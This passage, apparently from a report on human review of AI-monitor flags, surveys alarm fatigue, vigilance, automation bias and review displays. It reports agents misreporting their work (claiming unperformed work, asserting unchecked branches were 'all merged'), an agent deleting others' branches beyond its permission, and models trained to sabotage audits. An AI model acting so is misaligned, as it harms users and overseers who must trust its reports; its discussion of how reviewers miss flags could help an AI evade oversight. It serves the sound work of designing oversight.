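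The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. Its members were also right much less often when they escalated an alarm to a senior analyst, with a median precision of 33% against 80% in the other group. Most of this gap follows from the larger share of false alarms, though the paper treats it as a decline in performance. The averages imply that the group with fewer false alarms escalated about 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones. At the same rates, the group with more false alarms would have had a precision of about 31%, because it saw 43 false alarms and only seven real ones. That group did catch a smaller share of real alarms on average (69%), but this difference could be due to chance.

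In this experiment, unreliable alarms clearly slowed people down, but there is little sign that they made people worse at the task. A company that times its reviewers on a test in which half the flags are real may therefore underestimate how many reviewers it needs. The result is much less reassuring about distrust over the long run, because each session took less than an hour and one alarm in seven was real, compared with one flag in 144 under setting B. At a rate as low as setting B's, the prevalence effect would also push reviewers towards dismissing flags, even if they trusted the monitor completely.

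### Time pressure and shallow checks

If one full-time reviewer had to clear all of setting B's flags, they would have about 2.4 minutes for each instead of five. Some security operations centres add to time pressure by judging analysts on how many alerts they close, which Alahmadi and colleagues link to errors and burnout. Such a target would encourage reviewers of AI actions to dismiss flags, because upholding one usually leads to more work.

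In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), users of AI agents also described checking less when they were rushing, when the stakes seemed low, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. Some had decided not to check, while others realised they had stopped only when something went wrong.

The researchers then watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Unknown to the participants, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent defect that those tests missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could inspect the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

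Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Neither a long queue nor the rarity of problems can explain this, since there were only six tasks and four of them had a problem.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the supplied tests, but in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to look over its work. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Tests with only ordinary charges would miss this error, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it. Participants produced evidence that exposed the agent's error in 35 of the 71 cases, but in five of those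 they didn't realize what it meant.

People who caught a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. Still, if a proper check of a transcript takes closer to 10 minutes than five, setting B needs about four full-time reviewers instead of two. Extra time alone is not enough, because a reviewer can easily spend it rereading the summary instead of looking for the engineer's permission.

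Participants in the experiment may also have relaxed quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. Overall, people caught no more silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before. If the pattern is real, reviewers who become more careful after finding a genuine problem may relax again within a few false alarms.

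No monitor had warned these participants about the code. A flag might make a dedicated reviewer more suspicious, but it would not indicate which test would settle the question.

### The vigilance decrement

The third explanation is that people get worse at spotting things the longer they watch. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to British radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes of a shift and fewer aircraft after 45. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and notice when it jumped two positions instead of the usual one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute limits for work that needs constant vigilance.

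Hundreds of studies followed, and laboratory experiments found the largest declines when events came quickly and when people had to compare what they saw with something they remembered. Regulators have taken these declines into account. European rules let airport screeners look at X-ray images for no more than 20 to 30 minutes before a break, and English guidance for staff who examine cervical samples called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

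Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where missing a target has no real consequences. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, looked for the decline in ordinary work. In England's breast screening programme, two people read every woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, the last women get two tired readers. In a random half of the batches, the trial reversed the order for one reader, so that the women one reader saw last, the other saw first.

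The trial covered 1.19 million women and 360 readers. Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection, with readers finding cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. Individual readers were also just as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, but the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

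One objection was that the batches were too short. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory studies detection usually keeps declining for 25 to 35 minutes. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore used the same data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading that many took most of them over two hours. The researchers also counted cancers that doctors discovered in the three years after screening, to include the ones readers had missed. Detection still did not decline. Readers sped up from about 74 seconds per case to 55, and the share of women they called back fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

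This follow-up is weaker evidence than the trial because the readers decided when to stop. Perhaps those who felt tired took a break and the rest carried on. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared sessions of similar length, which rules out some versions of this problem, but we still don't know what would happen if a manager made everyone continue for two hours.

Results differed slightly in Norway's screening programme. In records from 610,104 women, cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. The Norwegian decline may not be due to time on the task, because radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries may have become stricter about whom they called back as they went on. English readers call back women with very slight signs of cancer, so they could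 become somewhat stricter without missing many cancers, while Norwegian readers may have been less able to do so.

This counts as a vigilance decrement under some definitions but not others. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines the term as a fall in the share of real cases detected or a rise in the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. By that definition, the English readers had a vigilance decrement, although their patients were no worse off. A company that reviews AI actions mainly needs to know whether reviewers late in a session dismiss real problems that they would have upheld earlier. The mammogram studies suggest that this depends on how strict the reviewer was to begin with.

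### Shifts, breaks and daily caps

Reading transcripts is much more like reading mammograms than like watching Mackworth's clock, because a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it, whereas each jump of the clock hand could be seen only as it happened. There is therefore no good reason to impose a 30-minute limit on people who read transcripts at their own pace. A person who watches an agent live, ready to stop it before it acts, has a job closer to the radar operator's, and the 30-minute limit is a sensible starting point there.

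Control over pace may matter as much as shift length. The 2024 paper describes a study in which airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20-minute sessions, and reported being more engaged. Screeners' performance did decline over time when images came at a high rate. A long queue might therefore cause a vigilance decrement in reviewers who otherwise wouldn't have one.

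Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers work through long, uninterrupted sessions if they want to, partly because false alarms fall as the session goes on. Readers in England called back about 5% of women at the start of the day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, but just over 3% late in a long session. Breaks seem to make people more willing to raise a concern, so a company that fears missed sabotage far more than wasted investigations might prefer shorter sessions. Until someone tests this with agent transcripts, a simple precaution is to put the most serious flags at the start of a session and shuffle the rest, so that the same kind of flag doesn't always come last.

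None of these studies tested a daily cap on cases. English mammogram readers have a minimum of 5,000 women a year, but the trial did not record how many hours they worked. A company would have to base a cap on how long a proper check takes. If reviewers can read carefully for six hours a day, five minutes per flag allows 72 flags each, and setting B's 201 flags per working day need three people. At 10.8 minutes per flag, the cap falls to 33 and the same queue needs about six. If the company has only two reviewers, it should leave the excess flags unread and count them, because otherwise the reviewers will have to spend less time on each flag.

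## How accurately people judge code and agent transcripts

A reviewer who is rested, has plenty of time and reads every flag properly can still reach the wrong verdict if they don't understand what the agent did. In a small 2025 pilot, 11 people had 90 seconds to judge each code sample. The median participant was right on 60% of samples, compared with 69% at best for the weak AI model that served as the monitor. Nobody can read unfamiliar code carefully in 90 seconds, so the pilot doesn't show how well careful reviewers do. Better evidence comes from programmers, who routinely check each other's code before adding it to a shared project.

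### Finding security flaws in code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws of three common types, and none of the developers found all seven. Developers with more years of experience were not reliably better at finding the flaws.

The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. We would expect this if they differed partly in how sure they had to be before reporting a flaw, so a company that hired whoever found the most flaws would be selecting for readiness to report them as well as for skill.

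A later online experiment helps to separate failing to look for a flaw from being unable to recognize it. Its 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They were much better at noticing this when it left the code open to a well-known kind of attack. Prompting participants and having them review the code again helped, but many still couldn't find the flaw when it wasn't linked to a familiar attack.

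People who found the flaw only after the prompt presumably knew enough to recognise it but hadn't been looking for it, while those who missed it twice probably lacked the knowledge. A monitor's flag is also a prompt, so it should help the first group more. Whether participants found the flaw also depended partly on their security awareness when writing code and how often they reviewed code, both of which are closer to the task than years of programming.

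Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied code reviews in the Chromium OS project, note that many open-source projects with mandatory review still discover large numbers of security flaws after release.

Reading more slowly may help, but the evidence is ambiguous. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) mentions an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The extra time may have helped them find the bugs, or they may have kept looking because they had already noticed something wrong.

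### Judging what an AI wrote

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers judge AI-written assertions, a much smaller task than reviewing a transcript. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have suggested that people could check AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code an AI produces.

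In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, about half of them wrong. One wrong assertion was about a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, listing each number once. The assertion looked reasonable, but it required the answer to contain 1 twice if the first list did.

Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about four out of five in both cases.

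If we treat an incorrect assertion as a harmful flag, these programmers had a hit rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.68 for the imaginary reviewer who upheld 80% of harmful flags and 20% of harmless ones. Their c was about 0.3, so they also leaned towards accepting assertions as correct. This can't be because incorrect assertions were rare, since half of the assertions were wrong.

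Suppose reviewers did equally well on the 504 flags left after the second filter in the first worked example, 62 of which were harmful. They would uphold about 30 of the harmful flags and 115 of the harmless ones, so only about a fifth of the upheld flags would be real problems. Actual reviewers could easily do better, since a transcript contains more clues than a single line of code, but they also have much more to read and can expect fewer real problems.

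Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Overall, the comments didn't improve accuracy. People did worse with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with accurate ones, but even the bad comments made them more confident than no comment did. Anthropic's reviewers start from a written summary of each flagged transcript, and a misleading summary could plausibly affect them in the same way.

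Ten more developers thought aloud while judging assertions. They often compared each part of an assertion with the function's documentation. This is a sensible way to find a missing requirement, but it can fail when every phrase seems to match and the logic is still wrong.

Programmers seem to pay extra attention to code when they know an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files in which parts of the code were labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of it. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more detailed inspection. The experiment did not measure whether they found more faults. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code,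 which is a measure of effort rather than accuracy.

Of the 32 practitioners, 14 used the prompt printed on the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of the code. This finding is more useful for transcript review because a reviewer who reads the engineer's request before judging the agent's commands does much the same thing.

### Reconstructing an agent's work

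Transcripts can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Programmers often reject changes from agents for being too large, according to *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026), but a reviewer of flagged actions can't reject a transcript for being too long.

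The agent's own account of its work is shorter but unreliable. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 code changes submitted by agents, in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a claim of work the agent hadn't done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports the same problem in research tasks. An agent may report a result its code doesn't produce, or a method its logs show it never ran, and a person who reads only the report can't detect either problem.

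Passi and Singh's own fieldwork shows what a proper check can involve. They observed a computational biology laboratory, run jointly by biologists and computer scientists, that was testing how well agents do routine research. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent initially passed.

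The team found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". To see the problem, a reviewer had to read the analysis and know why biologists measure each fly separately. A good programmer who didn't know biology might have thought the shortcut was harmless.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher had a quick way to check this by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong.

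But that plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. The analysis uses both Python, a programming language that counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the lines still alternate. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to know about the two conventions and compare the frame numbers.

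In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person who read the whole transcript would therefore have had a chance to catch most of these failures, although we can't tell from these figures how many people would have noticed the contradiction. In the other 28% of failed runs, the transcript contained no such contradiction before the failure, so a reviewer would have needed outside information.

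People can agree quite well on where an agent went wrong if they go through its steps one by one. Two annotators did this for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. This is encouraging, but two people can agree because they both missed the same error.

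Ordinary users do less well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. With a new display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

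A better display also can't supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks. Estes and colleagues considered whether an agent's transcript could provide 11 things that code reviewers want to know. The transcript directly shows which model made a change and what prompt it had. It helps only partly with most of the others, such as whether the change works. The transcript may show that a test passed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the test exercised the change, and the agent may have written the test itself. The transcript doesn't help when a change requires specialist expertise. This analysis was theoretical, and Estes and colleagues have yet to test their proposed summaries on reviewers.

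### Judging a model from its worst transcripts

The best result for human reading comes from a somewhat different task, deciding whether a whole model is trustworthy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work openly. An automated auditor produced scores and a report for each model, but on its own it exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher then read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

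The automated auditor nearly always marked the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these cases got lost when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The person solved that problem by reading the worst cases directly, and did not have to notice anything the auditor had missed in them. A report that listed those cases instead of averaging them might have solved much of the problem without a person.

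This is also about as easy as such a task gets. The models didn't try to hide what they were doing, and three of the five were saboteurs. The researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so we can infer little from the result about how a new reviewer would do. One blatant transcript is also enough to identify a saboteur, whereas someone reviewing a single flag has to judge that transcript, whatever it contains. On the other hand, the other two models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. With better-behaved models for comparison, the automated auditor would have found all three saboteurs by itself.

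Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage, which can look like honest mistakes, to be much harder to find. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) supports this expectation. In the study, 25 people had 90 minutes per transcript and help from AI, but they did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research.

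### The parts of a reviewer's skill

Passi and Singh think effective oversight of agents requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The first two affect whether a reviewer reaches the right verdict, and the others affect whether anyone can act on it. For reviewers of flagged actions, it helps to divide knowledge into knowledge of the domain, the local system and how agents fail. Reviewers also need enough time and the right tools to check their suspicions. Years of programming mostly build domain knowledge, which may be one reason they predict so little about a reviewer's accuracy.

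A case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log shows how these parts fit together. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches are on the user's computer, while remote ones are on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

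Suppose the agent deleted 14 branches and told the user that it had removed "14 old branches, all merged", and a monitor flagged the deletion afterwards. A branch is merged when the main version of the code already includes its changes.

*Knowledge of the domain* lets the reviewer recognize which facts matter. Deleting a merged branch usually loses nothing of value, but deleting an unmerged one can remove the only shared copy of somebody's work. A reviewer who understands this will want to know whether all 14 branches were really merged and whether the user meant the remote ones. Without that knowledge, a reviewer may see every deletion as alarming, or may be reassured by the word "merged" without knowing what to check.

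*Knowledge of the local system* lets the reviewer understand what these particular branches were for. The team may keep each old version of its product on a branch that it never merges. Such a branch would look abandoned to an outsider, since nobody has touched it for a year, but customers may still depend on it. The reviewer may also know that the server keeps deleted branches for a month. That makes the mistake less serious but the flag more urgent, because somebody has to restore the branches before the month is up.

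*Knowledge of how agents fail* helps a reviewer judge which parts of an agent's account to distrust. Anthropic has found that agents can be overeager and sometimes assume a branch is theirs when it belongs to someone else. It instructs its automated classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise, and not to read a request to clean up branches as permission to delete them in bulk. A reviewer who knows this will look beyond the user's request, which sounds like permission, and search the transcript for a command that checked whether the branches were merged. If there isn't one, and the agent selected branches only by the date of their last change, then its claim that all 14 were merged was a guess.

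*Time and tools* let the reviewer find out whether the guess was right. With access to the server, they can compare each deleted branch with the main version. Suppose 12 were merged, but one held an old version of the product and another a colleague's unfinished work. The reviewer can also ask the user, who says they meant only the branches on their own computer. The reviewer should now uphold the flag. Without access to the server or the user, the reviewer could have established only that the agent had not checked its claim.

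If all 14 branches had been merged and the user had wanted them gone from the server, most reviewers would dismiss the flag on this same transcript, although some might still object that the agent was merely lucky. The right verdict depends almost entirely on facts outside the transcript, so a reviewer who can't obtain them would have a low d′ on cases like this, however carefully they read.

One person doesn't need to have all these kinds of knowledge. Researchers in AI control probably know more than most engineers about how agents fail, but they can't know the conventions of every team in the company. The engineer who made the request knows the local system, so asking them a quick question may help a reviewer more than spending another half hour on the transcript.

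The reviewer can uphold this flag without deciding whether the agent meant harm. A careless agent and a malicious one could both have deleted the colleague's unfinished work with the same command and the same false assurance. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine many of the model's mistakes together and check, for example, whether the branches it wrongly deletes belong to safety researchers more often than expected by chance.

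## How the monitor's verdict sways the reviewer

By the time a reviewer opens the flag on the 14 deleted branches, the monitor has already given the deletion a suspicion score, and another model has usually written a summary. Both are useful clues, but people can give a machine's verdict more weight than the evidence supports, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

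A reviewer makes an omission error if they dismiss a harmful deletion because it has a low score, or because the summary describes it as routine tidying. This can also happen within a transcript. If the monitor highlights one command and the reviewer finds a good explanation for it, they may never read the earlier command that did the damage. A reviewer makes a commission error if they uphold a flag on a harmless action because it has a high score, without checking what the user had allowed.

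Ignoring the score would also be a mistake. In the first worked example, 504 flags survived the second filter and 62 of them were harmful. Suppose the monitor gave high scores to 60% of the harmful flags (37) and 10% of the harmless ones (44). A high score should raise the reviewer's estimate that a flag is harmful from 12% to about 46%, and a low score should reduce it to about 6%. But a reviewer who upheld every flag with a high score and dismissed the rest would miss 25 of the 62 harmful flags, and more than half of the flags they upheld would be false alarms.

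These percentages apply before the reviewer has read anything. The monitor and the reviewer assess the same transcript, so if the word "delete" both raised the monitor's score and made the reviewer suspicious, the high score gives the reviewer almost no new evidence.

### From cockpits to mammograms

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about cockpit design. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

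The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was worth having if every event mattered equally. But in AI monitoring some actions matter more than others, and the few a monitor gets wrong could include the most harmful ones.

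The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken some of the responsibility off them tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference. Telling students that they must check the instructions did not reliably help either. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. A label reminding reviewers to check an AI-written summary would probably do very little, although reviewers have much more time than the students, who had ten seconds before a gauge left its red zone.

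Experts doing familiar work can be swayed too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. They were also the most likely to accept suggested ratings that were too severe.

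### Doctors with a language model

Advice from a language model comes in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive than a numeric score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

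The doctors who received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment. Since only half of their cases contained an error, the drop on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

Neither this trial nor the mammogram study included a group that received no advice. The gap between people given good advice and those given bad advice therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A company deciding whether to show its reviewers a score needs to know the two effects separately.

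In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some scans had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clearly normal without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the task closely resembles reviewing a harmless action that a monitor has flagged.

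Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the harm more directly. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor abandoned the right answer.

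Other recent studies seem to have found much less automation bias, partly because they divide by a different total. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), but the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Good advice corrected only 29 mistakes, so the advice caused more errors than it corrected. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgments more often, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

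The rate is lower still in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists adopted a mistake from the AI in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists adopted about one in ten of its mistakes. The share of mistakes adopted is the relevant figure for a company that wants reviewers to catch a monitor's errors. A reviewer who always copies a monitor that is nearly always right will also have a very low overall error rate, but adds no protection.

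### Experts doing their usual work

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why studies disagree about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found it and four that found little or none, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who judged things like whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. Three others gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found little or no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

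Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in a task do as little as they can, and that accepting the AI's answer is the least work. This is plausible, but with so few studies it is hard to rule out other explanations. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something that has already happened.

In the mammogram study, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that experts are safe. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, cautions against applying the study's percentages to everyday practice, because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time after the first ten. A more reliable system wouldn't necessarily do less damage per error, because people would have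 more reason to trust it.

Professional reviewers of AI actions have a stake in the outcome and do the task regularly, so studies of online workers are a poor guide to how professionals behave. But professionals are not experts on everything in a transcript. A control researcher may easily spot a monitor's mistake about how agents fail, but accept its mistaken claim that a team no longer needs an old branch.

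### Discounting the monitor

People can also give a machine's verdict too little weight. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this algorithmic aversion. In a review queue, the most likely cause is a long run of false alarms. Like the people in the alarm experiments described earlier, a reviewer whose flags are 88% false would learn to expect the next one to be false too.

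Much of this scepticism is justified, because most of those flags should be dismissed. Reviewers go wrong when they treat a high score, which in the example means a 46% chance of harm, the same as a low score, which means 6%. They also go wrong when they extend their distrust from one type of flag to another. A monitor may raise many false alarms about force pushes that users have permitted, yet be very reliable at flagging agents that use other people's passwords. A company could counter these errors by showing reviewers how often past flags of the same type and with similar scores turned out to be real, provided someone had checked.

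A reviewer can trust the monitor's low scores too much and its high scores too little, and so dismiss flags in both cases. Comparing their verdicts at different scores would reveal this, but asking them how much they trust the monitor would not.

### Evidence without a verdict

The best evidence about what to show reviewers comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online workers checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The workers were split into ten groups of about 72 people. Nine groups saw different versions of the assistant's output, and the tenth worked without help.

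The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts were right on only about 60% of them. People without help were right 71.3% of the time on the sentences the assistant judged correctly and 61.5% of the time on those it got wrong. Showing people the search results and quotations, but no verdict, raised their accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences the assistant judged correctly. On those it got wrong, their accuracy was 64%, which was not significantly different from working alone.

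When people saw the quotations together with the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence level also misled people, even without the reasoning, but the evidence that a verdict alone misled them was weaker. This happened despite repeated warnings that the assistant's output could be misleading.

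Jain and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for each verdict. This neither misled nor helped them, and they may have ignored the arguments.

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also saw cited sources as evidence, but alongside the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and they thought none of the sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, it seems risky to assume that evidence will keep people from being swayed by a verdict they see at the same time.

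Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

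For the deleted branches, this suggests showing the user's request and the agent's commands first, with the relevant passages marked. The raw transcript is the most complete record, but it can take half an hour to read, so quotations help guide the reviewer through it. Software should copy them directly from the transcript, because a model might alter them. Even accurate quotations can mislead if, for example, the monitor quotes the deletion but leaves out a later message in which the user approved it. Each quotation should link to its place in the transcript so the reviewer can read what came before and after.

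The monitor's reasons are more useful to the reviewer as claims to check than as conclusions to accept. For example, "The agent never checked whether the branches were merged" gives the reviewer a specific fact to verify, while "This is a reckless deletion" mostly gives them a conclusion.

A display that helps reviewers at first may stop helping as they improve. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. Quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence level, now made people less accurate than they were working alone. A company that tests a display on new reviewers should test it again once they become good at the job.

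### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers can record a provisional verdict before they see the monitor's score, then revise that verdict once they have seen it. Hiding the score permanently would waste useful information. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Those who formed a view first tended to use the AI more appropriately and judge more accurately. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. They say that over-reliance is often a rational way to save effort. Requiring a first decision removes some of the effort people would save by deferring to the AI.

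When the advice is good, average accuracy may be much the same whether reviewers see the monitor's verdict before or after making their own judgement. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion. The case for judging first is strongest when the monitor is wrong, and an average over mostly good advice can hide any benefit in those cases.

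Recording a first judgment doesn't guarantee independence either. The dermatology doctors had already written down the right answer in the 17 cases where they abandoned it. But it was only possible to tell that the AI had changed their minds because their first answers were recorded. A company that kept both verdicts could measure a reviewer's d′ without the monitor's help, then check whether seeing the monitor's score improved d′ or only made the reviewer copy the monitor.

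The most obvious drawback of a provisional verdict is the time it takes. If it added two minutes to each flag, setting B's 1,007 flags would take another 34 hours a week, most of a full-time job. People may also stick to their first answer. When the dermatology doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer in 36% of cases. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms will usually start with a dismissal, so sticking to it would cause more misses.

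The monitor's verdict is also hard to hide completely. If software sorts the queue by score, the reviewer can guess that the first flag scored highly. Even in a shuffled queue, the reviewer knows that the monitor flagged every item, unless the company mixes in unflagged actions.

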